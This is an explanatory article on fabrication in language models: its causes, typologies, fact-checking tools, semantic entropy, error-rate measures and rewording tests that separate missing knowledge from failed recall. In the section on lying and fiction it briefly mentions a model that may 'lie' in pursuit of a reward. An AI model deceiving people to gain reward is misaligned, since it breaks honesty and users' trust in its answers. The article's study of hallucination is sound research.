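# Types of fabrication in language models, their causes and what reduces each

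## What fabrication is and how a language model produces it

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a question, a model writes the reply piece by piece. Fabrication is content that the model invents and presents as fact. For example, a reply may cite a court ruling that no court issued, or give a birth date for someone whose birth date nobody recorded, in the same tone as the correct sentences around it. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination", a word that some use more broadly. The consequences can be serious. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions invented citations in legal filings and an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares, which led to a case against the airline.

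### How an answer comes about

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the tokens so far, computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this one comes next, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

During pretraining, the developer runs a large body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its predictions) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, the algorithm lowers the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which does not measure whether the text is true. The model learns facts because the training text repeats them. For example, "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is"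 often enough for the weights to favour that word. What a model can draw from its weights, without documents or search, is its parametric knowledge. A fact that appeared in two or three documents may have left hardly a trace in the weights, but the model still computes probabilities for the next token, and one token still has the highest.

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample dialogues, then have people or automated checks score its answers, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the model's helpful, confident manner comes from this stage, as does much of any tendency it has to say that it does not know.

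Fabrication also depends on how the model picks the next token. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose, to simplify, that a question about an obscure botanist leaves three candidate birth years: 1871 with probability 1/2, and 1868 and 1874 with 1/4 each. At T = 1, repeated runs will produce all three. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and when T is close to zero the answer is practically always 1871. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe temperature as a trade-off between likely output and varied output with more risk of error. For the botanist, though, a low temperature only makes the guess repeatable. The reader sees "She was born in 1871" but not that the model gave that year a probability of 1/2. The year also becomes input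 for everything that follows, so the model may well write later that she was 29 in 1900.

Besides its weights, the model draws on the text in its input, such as the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, or a contract the user has pasted in. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds documents and adds them to the input, and the model is supposed to answer from them. But its predictions still depend on both weights and input, so a strong habit from pretraining can override the document. Many current models also generate "thinking", intermediate text before the final answer that gives them room to work through steps or drop a first guess. They produce this text token by token too, and a wrong early step can make later ones wrong as well. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point to models that fail to backtrack and keep elaborating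 a flawed premise.

The text a language model generates does not show what each sentence is based on. De Boer and colleagues compare this to a failure of source monitoring in people, who may lose track of where a memory came from. They add that recent models show some self-monitoring, but that it is rudimentary and depends on the prompt. Shao expects such errors to continue as long as next-token prediction remains the core mechanism.

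### Fabrication, error, lying and fiction

Whether a statement counts as invented depends on what it is supposed to agree with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering would not. The paper's definition therefore has three settings: a reference that fixes what is true, a specification of how much of it the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those settings.

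This is a useful discipline, but it misses some inventions. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model describes Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, and gives it two million inhabitants. They mark that claim "unknown" because nothing in the reference settles it, and they don't count unknown claims as hallucinations, even though the model made up the figure. A detail is fabricated if neither the input nor anything the model learned supports it, whether or not somebody can refute it. By the same reasoning, a guessed birth year is a fabrication even if it happens to be right.

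Ordinary error differs from fabrication because it has a source, or at least a traceable slip. Shao recounts how Google's AI Overview in February 2025 repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. de Boer and colleagues likewise describe a model that reproduces false training data as misinformed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* also distinguishes fabrication from systematic failures of reasoning and from answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong. The distinction is not always clear, since a model that miscopies a digit from a report produces a figure that no source contains.

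Lying requires an intention to deceive, and Shao argues that these systems produce falsehoods without beliefs or communicative goals of their own. The semantic-entropy paper allows that a model may "lie" in pursuit of a reward, but treats this as a separate mechanism. People can also lie by deliberately passing off a model's inventions as genuine. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes this act from the model's output, which implies no human-like intent.

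When a novelist asks for a seventeenth-century peace treaty between two imaginary duchies, a model that invents one is doing what the user wanted, but the same treaty in a history essay would be a fabrication. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe creativity as deliberate and goal-driven and hallucination as unintended, but concede that there is a grey zone. In practice, the difference is whether the reader knows the content is invented. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a typical feature of hallucination that the answer often gives no sign of being made up.

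### Why some authors avoid "hallucination"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) justified applying the term to generated text because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated perception, seems real and is hard to tell from the genuine thing. It defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which suited translation and summarisation because both work from a source text. According to Liu and colleagues, the word then spread to general factual falsehood and later to the actions of models that operate software. Its meaning is still unsettled. Venkit and colleagues, whose work *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises, examined 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners, and found that researchers' definitions also differ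 from what affected users experience.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that "hallucination" implies perception, which language models lack. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories produced without intent to deceive, though they grant that fewer readers know it. De Boer and colleagues agree for text, but find "hallucination" a better fit for speech recognition, where a program turns sound into words and sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worry that the term stigmatizes people who really do hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation" instead.

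"Fabrication" also has supporters. Emsley's editorial *ChatGPT* (2023), in the journal *Schizophrenia*, uses "fabrications and falsifications" in its title. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists "fact fabrication" among the viable replacements, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". *Confabulation* (2024) argues that "confabulation" better signals the absence of malicious intent. That is a fair worry about tone, but "confabulation" has two conflicting technical meanings. The semantic-entropy paper uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that no rewording or sampling setting corrects, which would exclude the sotorasib case. "Fabrication" has less of this problem, although the health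 review restricts it to non-existent sources, data, documents and testimonies.

### Four patterns

Inventions differ in how they seem to arise, and four patterns cover most of the ground. The examples below are made up.

| Pattern | Example | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Asked when a village library opened, a model answers "1911". No text it has seen gives the date. | The model lacks the fact or the input it would need, and its training favoured a fluent answer over declining. |
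| Attribution error | A model supports a claim about barley with an article by "Hartmann and Lee" that nobody wrote, or with a real article that never mentions barley. | The form of a reference is easy to reproduce, and the model keeps no reliable link between a claim and its origin. |
| Recall failure | Asked who founded a small museum, a model gives the wrong name. Asked what the actual founder is known for, it names the museum. | The weights hold the fact, but the question as asked does not bring it out. |
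| Fictional coherence | In a company history, a model adds a fire that destroyed the first workshop. | The detail fits the text, story or role so far, and nothing marks the point where the known facts stop. |

These are working labels, and no standard classification includes them all. Some of the causes are also less certain than others. For gap-filling, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes training objectives that reward fluent answers as a commonly cited explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying the explanation has been demonstrated.

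One output can also show several patterns. If a user asks for a short profile of a little-known engineer, with sources, the model may guess the birth year, name the wrong employer when it would have named the right one if asked more directly, cite an obituary that doesn't exist, and invent a childhood spent taking radios apart. Each of these problems may need a different remedy.

### What the published classifications sort by

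The oldest division, into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, comes from research on tasks where a model works from a source text. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones add information that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and that may even be true. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and the model writes in its summary that the company beat it, the error is intrinsic. A second division separates factuality errors, where the output is wrong about the world, from faithfulness errors, where it is inconsistent with the instructions, the input or its own logic. Alansari and Luqman further divide factuality errors into contradictions of known facts and fabrications that nobody can verify.

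*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) refines this second division into eleven categories. Seven belong to faithfulness: the wrong type of task, a missed requirement, contradiction of the input, baseless information, omission, contradiction within the output, and structural incoherence. The other four belong to factuality: Factual Recall Error, Factual Inference Error (facts that the output misinterprets or leaves incomplete), Fabricated Entity, and Fictional Attribution, which covers any invented information about a real entity, including quotes.

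*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) sorts hallucinations into three types using a sentence encoder, a separate model that converts text into a point in space so that similar texts lie close together. Type I answers lie closer to the question than to the document they should have drawn on. Type II answers fall outside the region where plausible replies to the question cluster, and Type III answers fall inside it but are wrong.

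The schemes correspond roughly to the four patterns, as follows. This correspondence is an interpretation of the schemes' definitions, and none of the sources proposes it.

| Pattern | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Factuality or faithfulness | Categories in Xu and colleagues | Types in Marín |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Mostly extrinsic | Either | Fabricated Entity, Fictional Attribution, baseless information | I, II or III |
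| Attribution error | Either | Either | Fabricated Entity, Fictional Attribution, contradiction of the input | I, II or III |
| Recall failure | Intrinsic, if a reference answer serves as the source | Factuality | Factual Recall Error, Factual Inference Error | Mostly III |
| Fictional coherence | Mostly extrinsic | Either | Fabricated Entity, Fictional Attribution, baseless information | I, II or III |

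The schemes give gap-filling and fictional coherence identical entries, although the first starts from a missing fact and the second from a story that needs another detail. This is because the entries are based on comparing the output with a reference.

Factual Recall Error seems to be an exception, since Xu and colleagues define it by the model's inability to recall or access knowledge. But they made their training examples by instructing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to alter correct texts so that each fitted a category. A "recall error" in that collection is therefore a wrong fact that GPT-4o was instructed to insert. The detector trained on these examples assigned the right category 83.05% of the time on their own test set. It did much worse on recall errors, often labelling them as no hallucination, and its F1 score for them, which combines precision and recall, was 35.90 out of 100.

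Marín acknowledges this limit. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally good replies in form to a question about Australia's capital, so they lie close together. On 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Marín's measure scored 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, does classify hallucinations by how the model fails. The three proposed types are drift towards vague generalities when context is weak, confident convergence on the wrong region of meaning, and questions for which the model has no relevant structure. Korun measured how eleven older models, including BERT and GPT-2, arrange single words in space and found the clusters that the theory needs. But the evidence falls well short of supporting the classification, because Korun sorted no actual hallucinations into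 the three types.

Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether some rewording of the question gets the right answer, which is more helpful for choosing a fix. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. Classified by appearance, this is a factuality error that contradicts a known fact, a Factual Recall Error, and probably Type III, but the fix depends on the cause. If the training text ended before the announcement, the model has to use a search result or decline to answer. If the training text included the announcement but the question failed to bring it out, a different wording may be enough. If the model relied on a retrieved page that wrongly names Murakami, it needs a better page. If the conversation began as a story in which Murakami wins, someone has to tell the model that the story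 is over.

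## Checking whether a passage is invented and how often it happens

Before looking for a cause, the reader has to establish that the passage is wrong or unsupported. Most methods check single claims, because replies usually mix sound statements with invented ones, often within one sentence. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies generated by ChatGPT and found that about 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts.

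### Checking claim by claim

A checker first splits the passage into statements that each contain one piece of information, leaving out opinions. The checker then decides whether to compare each statement with the input or with real-world facts, looks it up, and labels it supported, contradicted or not verifiable.

Suppose a user pastes in a notice from a small clock museum and asks for a few lines for a travel guide. The model replies: "The museum reopened in May 2023 after a two-year renovation. Its 3,000 clocks include one by Thomas Tompion, who was born in Edinburgh. It is a delightful place to spend an afternoon." The museum and its notice are invented for this example, but Tompion was a real clockmaker. The last sentence of the reply is an opinion, so there are five claims to check.

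| Claim | Compared with | What the lookup finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum reopened in May 2023. | Input | The same month | Supported |
| The renovation took two years. | Input | Eighteen months | Contradicted |
| The museum has 3,000 clocks. | Input | The same number | Supported |
| One of the clocks is by Tompion. | Input, then world | Nothing in the notice, and no catalogue online | Not verifiable |
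| Tompion was born in Edinburgh. | World | Reference works give Bedfordshire | Contradicted |

Whether a detail missing from the source is a fault depends partly on what the user asked for. A summary should contain only what is in its source, so mentioning the Tompion clock in a summary of the notice would be a fault even if the museum owns one. In a travel guide, the claim can stay once someone has confirmed it with the museum.

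A contradicted claim may be a mistake rather than an invention. "Two years" could be careless rounding, and the Edinburgh birthplace could come from a mistaken web page. Searching for the wrong claim itself can help, since a page that contains it suggests that the model repeated somebody else's error. The Tompion clock is more likely to be a fabrication, but a failed search doesn't prove it. A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence when the source ought to mention it. For example, the search-assisted chatbot PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Min and colleagues found that her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her, and the claim counted as not supported.

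Splitting a reply into claims can introduce errors. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it" must become "the museum", but the rewording must not change the claim's meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitting model that replaces a man's wrong birth date with the correct one, so the faulty reply gets a high score. Claims with citations also need to be looked up. In the PerplexityAI biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had citations.

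### Automated checkers and judge models

Checking by hand is slow, and it cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography because the biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Their measure, FActScore, is the share of facts in a reply that a chosen source supports, averaged over all replies except refusals. When people checked the facts against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI scored 71.5%.

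To automate this, Min and colleagues had one model split the text into claims, a search step find Wikipedia passages, and another model act as judge. A judge model receives a claim, usually with some evidence, and returns a label. For each chatbot, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the human score. But the score is an average, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. Min and colleagues concede that the individual verdicts, which someone checking a single passage needs, are less dependable.

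Judge models do much worse without evidence. When ChatGPT judged the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, without seeing any passages, it gave them an accuracy score of 82.1%, while human checkers gave them 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's score fell to 47.6%. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that a judge model can itself hallucinate. A judge can also lack the facts it needs, which Xu and colleagues give as the main reason their detector missed so many recall errors.

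SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended automated checking beyond biographies by using searches. It also rewrites vague references and drops irrelevant claims, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only verifiable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account. It also rewards completeness. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, gives the formulas. If S of a reply's T claims have support, and K is the number of correct claims one would expect, then

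precision P = S/T, recall R = min(S/K, 1), F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Two of the five claims in the museum reply are supported, so P = 0.4. Its F1 is 0.44 if K is 4, but only 0.31 if K is 8. Amatya and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across a group of models and found that changing the group shifted F1 by more than 0.1 for identical replies. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting precision together with the number of supported claims.

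Most of the newer tools try to cut costs or split text more carefully. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the original, while FaStFact and VeriFastScore streamline the steps. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and splits only complex ones. The paper compares it with four other tools on sentences that people had already labelled. In the table, coverage is the share of sentences that received a verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of the tool's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Both measures are averages over one general and two scientific test sets, while the search counts come from the general set. All tools except VeriFastScore used GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model.

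| Tool | Searches per reply | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 20 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FaStFact | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

These results are poor, though some of the error may come from matching the tools' claims back to the original sentences. ElementCheck's narrow lead was reported by its own developers. On 2,468 sentences that both tools covered, VeriScore scored slightly higher, at 74.4% against ElementCheck's 73.8%.

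When a manual search is inconclusive, a more specific query will probably help more than additional results from the same query, judging by an experiment with ElementCheck. With ten search snippets per sentence, a version of the tool caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences, and with twenty snippets it caught 11%. When it instead ran a second, narrower search on the parts it had not settled, it caught 52%.

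The judge model also affects which mistakes the tool makes. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, ElementCheck caught 56% of unsupported sentences and wrongly rejected 13% of supported ones. With the stronger GPT-5.1, it caught 80% of unsupported sentences but wrongly rejected 33% of supported ones.

Amatya and colleagues found the same excess of rejections in VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Where both annotators had independently agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected as "unsupported". The audit was small, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, but it is a good reason to check rejected claims by hand before calling them inventions.

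The choice of evidence can affect scores even more than the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points and the models' ranking changed. Repeated scoring runs also extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the replies.

### Checking without looking anything up

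If a model has no firm basis for an answer, it may well give a different one when asked again. So SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023, samples several outputs and flags sentences on which they disagree, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). But a simple comparison of wording would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compares meanings instead.

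1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature that lets the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. Another language model can decide this.
3. Estimate the probability p of each meaning by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group, adjusted for length, and rescaling the totals so that they sum to one. If the developer does not disclose probabilities, use the share of answers in each group.
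4. Compute SE = −Σ p ln p over the groups. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same and grows as they spread out.

If ten answers about the obscure botanist from the previous section give 1871 five times, 1868 three times and 1874 twice, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and SE is 1.03. Ten different years would give an SE of 2.30, and ten answers of 1871 would give zero. A system can decline to answer, warn the user or run a search when SE is above a chosen threshold. A high SE marks the question as risky, but it doesn't show which of the answers, if any, is right.

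For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the passage into claims and had a model generate questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions. Regenerating each sentence would not work, because the new sentence might be about the person's family when the original was about their career.

Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording. The score is the probability that the method rates a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Grouping answers by meaning can still go wrong. In one case, "1998" and "1 October 1998" ended up in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

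This method cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. If the weights strongly favour a wrong birth year, all ten answers will contain it and SE will be zero, just as for a well-known fact. SE depends only on how the model's probability spreads over its own answers, not on the botanist's actual birth year. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example with five samples that share one wrong meaning. Taking more samples does not help, and a low temperature makes things worse because it produces agreement even on guesses.

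Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on errors that four models repeated in all of fifteen samples. It scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from how they selected the repeated errors. They also found that varying errors become rarer in larger models, while repeated errors do not. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also reports that confidently repeated errors are harder to detect in the four models tested.

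Checking with a second model may catch errors that asking the same model repeatedly misses. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time, the larger Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Agreement between two models is still weaker evidence than a good source, since both may have learned from the same incorrect pages.

### Measuring how often it happens

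Measuring how often a model fabricates requires counting labelled answers, and the result depends on how the count treats questions the model declines. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. Model A answers 500 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and declines 400. Model B answers 550 correctly and 430 incorrectly, and declines 20.

| Rate | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
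| Accuracy | right ÷ all | 50% | 55% |
| Errors among all questions | wrong ÷ all | 10% | 43% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 20% | 96% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 83% | 56% |
| Right minus wrong | (right − wrong) ÷ all | 40 points | 12 points |

Model B is more accurate, but model A does better on every other measure. Users can use the error rate among all questions to estimate how often to expect a wrong answer. The error rate among questions not answered correctly measures how often a model answers anyway when it has no right answer to give, which model B nearly always does. Both error rates would be zero for a model that declined every question, so they mean little without accuracy beside them.

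Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones combines the two into one score, on the assumption that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer instead does c times as much harm as a right one does good, model B scores higher only when 550 − 430c is greater than 500 − 100c, so c must be below about 0.15. A value that low may be acceptable for brainstorming quiz answers, but hardly for drug doses.

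The ranking of real models can also depend on whether we count right answers or wrong ones. Amatya and colleagues gave 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to a small Llama model before and after training it with FactGRPO, a method meant to make it more factual. The original model got 34 right and declined 812, leaving 154 wrong. The trained model got 52 right and declined 414, leaving 534 wrong. The small rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, while the number of wrong answers more than tripled.

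The error rate for long replies depends on whether claims or whole replies are counted. If 5% of a model's claims are unsupported and each reply contains 30 claims, about 79% of replies contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming errors occur independently. Scores also depend on how replies with no claims are treated. FAITH, another training method in the same comparison, left the model giving mostly one-word answers to open instructions, and many of these answers contained no claim to check. Precision was 0.101 when such replies counted as zero and 0.781 when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

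Every measured fabrication rate depends on the questions asked. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so a rate measured on famous people doesn't reliably predict how accurately the same model will describe a local historian.

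## Testing whether the model lacked the fact or failed to reach it

Looking up Thomas Tompion shows that he came from Bedfordshire, not Edinburgh, but it doesn't show why the model wrote "Edinburgh". The model may have lacked the fact and guessed, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it when asked for a travel guide. In the second case, adding a search system could be an unnecessary expense.

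One way to find out is to reword the question, without changing its content, and see whether the model ever gives the right answer. Kim and colleagues use this re-elicitation test to sort errors.

### The re-elicitation test

The test compares the model's answers with a verified answer, so that answer has to be looked up first. The test cannot be used to find out why a model invented a birth date for someone whose birth date nobody recorded, because there is no verified date to compare with.

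1. Turn the doubtful claim into a short question with one correct answer, such as "Where was the clockmaker Thomas Tompion born?", and put it to the model. The test continues only if the answer is wrong.
2. Write about ten paraphrases that add no information. "What was Thomas Tompion's birthplace?" is fine. "In which English county was Tompion born?" is not, because it rules out Edinburgh.
3. Put each paraphrase to the same model at a low temperature, with search switched off and no documents attached. Start a new conversation every time, since the model's first answer would otherwise become input for the next one.
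4. In some of the runs, add an instruction that allows the model to decline, such as "If uncertain, say: I don't know."
5. Mark each reply as right, wrong or uncertain. "I'm not sure, but perhaps London" counts as uncertain.

The table shows three possible outcomes for ten paraphrases. The counts are made up, while the labels come from Kim and colleagues.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Label | Likely explanation |
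|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | Semantic illusion | The weights hold the fact, but most wordings don't bring it out. |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | Expressed uncertainty | The fact is missing or hard to reach, and the model sometimes admits doubt. |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Confabulation | The fact is missing or hard to reach, and nothing in the replies warns the reader. |

Even one right answer out of ten is enough for a question to be labelled a "semantic illusion", though a score that low may look like a failure. The name comes from an experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that it was Noah's ark. Questions with this label typically have a low success rate: over 30 paraphrases, the median share of right answers was 0.17 for one of the two models in the study and 0.13 for the other.

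If none of the replies is right, a single "I don't know" among them is enough to label the question "expressed uncertainty", which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. This makes sense for sorting questions, but it can mislead someone who sees only one reply. In the made-up example, nine of the ten replies gave a wrong birthplace without any sign of doubt, and each of those is still a fabrication.

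### Why the labels can be wrong

A confabulation label means only that no wording tried so far has produced the right answer. If another paraphrase does, the error is relabelled a semantic illusion, and further paraphrases cannot reverse that. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the share of facts that a model cannot produce.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 13% of wordings. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that ten paraphrases all fail is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. With thirty paraphrases it falls to about 1.5%. Real paraphrases resemble each other, so the true chances are probably higher. In the study, labels from ten paraphrases agreed fairly well with labels from all thirty, at about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten is a reasonable default, but after ten confident failures it's worth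 trying ten or twenty more before building a search system because of the result.

Even many wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used three small models and sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When they added the correct answer to these lists by hand, the probe rated it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. They used only one wording per question, so a paraphrase might have led the model to produce some of these correct answers.

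A model's "I don't know" is also weak evidence that it lacks the fact. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that when a model answered "unsure", the right answer was often among the tokens it had rated most probable. On one set of questions, the top choice of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was right 17.2% of the time, but its top five choices included the right answer 57.9% of the time. Some of that gap could be luck, since five plausible answers may include the right one even if the model has no basis for preferring it.

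These experiments used small models, and larger ones may have stored far more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts tested, but cannot recall 25–33% of them without thinking. If such a model repeatedly gives confident wrong answers about a fact that appears in Wikipedia, it may therefore have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

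The test can also err in the other direction, because a right answer may be a lucky guess. Suppose a model lacks the fact and picks one of four cities at random each time. The chance that it picks the right one at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and the test would then misclassify the error as a semantic illusion. A low temperature reduces this risk because the guess then varies mostly with changes in wording. Questions about exact dates or unusual names also help because their answers are hard to guess, whereas yes/no questions are nearly useless for this test.

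A paraphrase can also produce a false success by hinting at the answer. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer after each paraphrase with its probability after the original question. The two hardly differed on average, even for questions that the models sometimes got right. Someone without access to probabilities can at least read each paraphrase to check whether it narrows the possible answers.

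### Whether the labels predict which fixes work

If the labels reflect different causes, the same fix should work better on some errors than on others. Kim and colleagues tested this on two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, using questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They labelled each question using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, which control how the model picks tokens. The decoding settings made little difference to the labels. Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, even though the model repeated its exact wording only 34% of the time.

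The instructions mattered a great deal. At first, all three asked for a short answer. The researchers then added a fourth, telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and labelled the questions again.

| Label | Share of wrong answers without the fourth instruction | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

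Nearly nine in ten confabulations disappeared, and most of these were replaced by expressions of uncertainty. A test that never lets the model decline will therefore greatly overstate how often it is stubbornly confident. However, one "I don't know" among many runs is enough to change the label, so these figures don't show that the instruction would reliably stop the model from guessing. The shares also come from a question set that the researchers built for the study, so they are weak evidence of how common each type of error is in everyday use.

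Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. Methods that rely on uncertainty signals corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in external knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that this figure wasn't higher because the added material often didn't contain the missing fact. Someone who adds a search step because an error was labeled a confabulation should therefore check that the search finds the answer.

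Under the fourth instruction, the uncertainty-based methods missed about half of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. They gave their highest hallucination scores to answers in which the model admitted it was unsure. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark mainly by flagging answers that already include a warning.

These results may seem circular, because a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the 14 methods didn't use the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This only partly answers the objection, because a question that a model gets wrong in every wording is probably harder than one it sometimes gets right. Almost any method would therefore correct fewer such errors, whether or not the model lacks the fact. The label still helps to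 predict whether a simple fix will work, even if it doesn't establish the cause of the error.

Research on hallucination seldom includes this check. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 (35%) defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. About 15% of the papers met the review's criteria on definition and uncertainty and concluded that a model needed new knowledge, but most of these had not tested whether a different wording would remove the error. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published claim that some type of error needs retrieval may therefore be based on a comparison that did not include rewording.

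### Separating knowledge from certainty

The re-elicitation test treats a model as confident unless it expresses doubt in words. But a model can flatly state an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, therefore sort wrong answers into four groups, based on whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is according to its probabilities.

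| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

One study tested for knowledge by putting each question to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B six times in the same wording. It counted a model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if none was. It set aside the questions in between, less than 6% of the total. Requiring six right answers is a much stricter standard for knowledge than requiring one. The standard for missing knowledge is looser, since a model that failed six times with one wording might have answered a paraphrase correctly.

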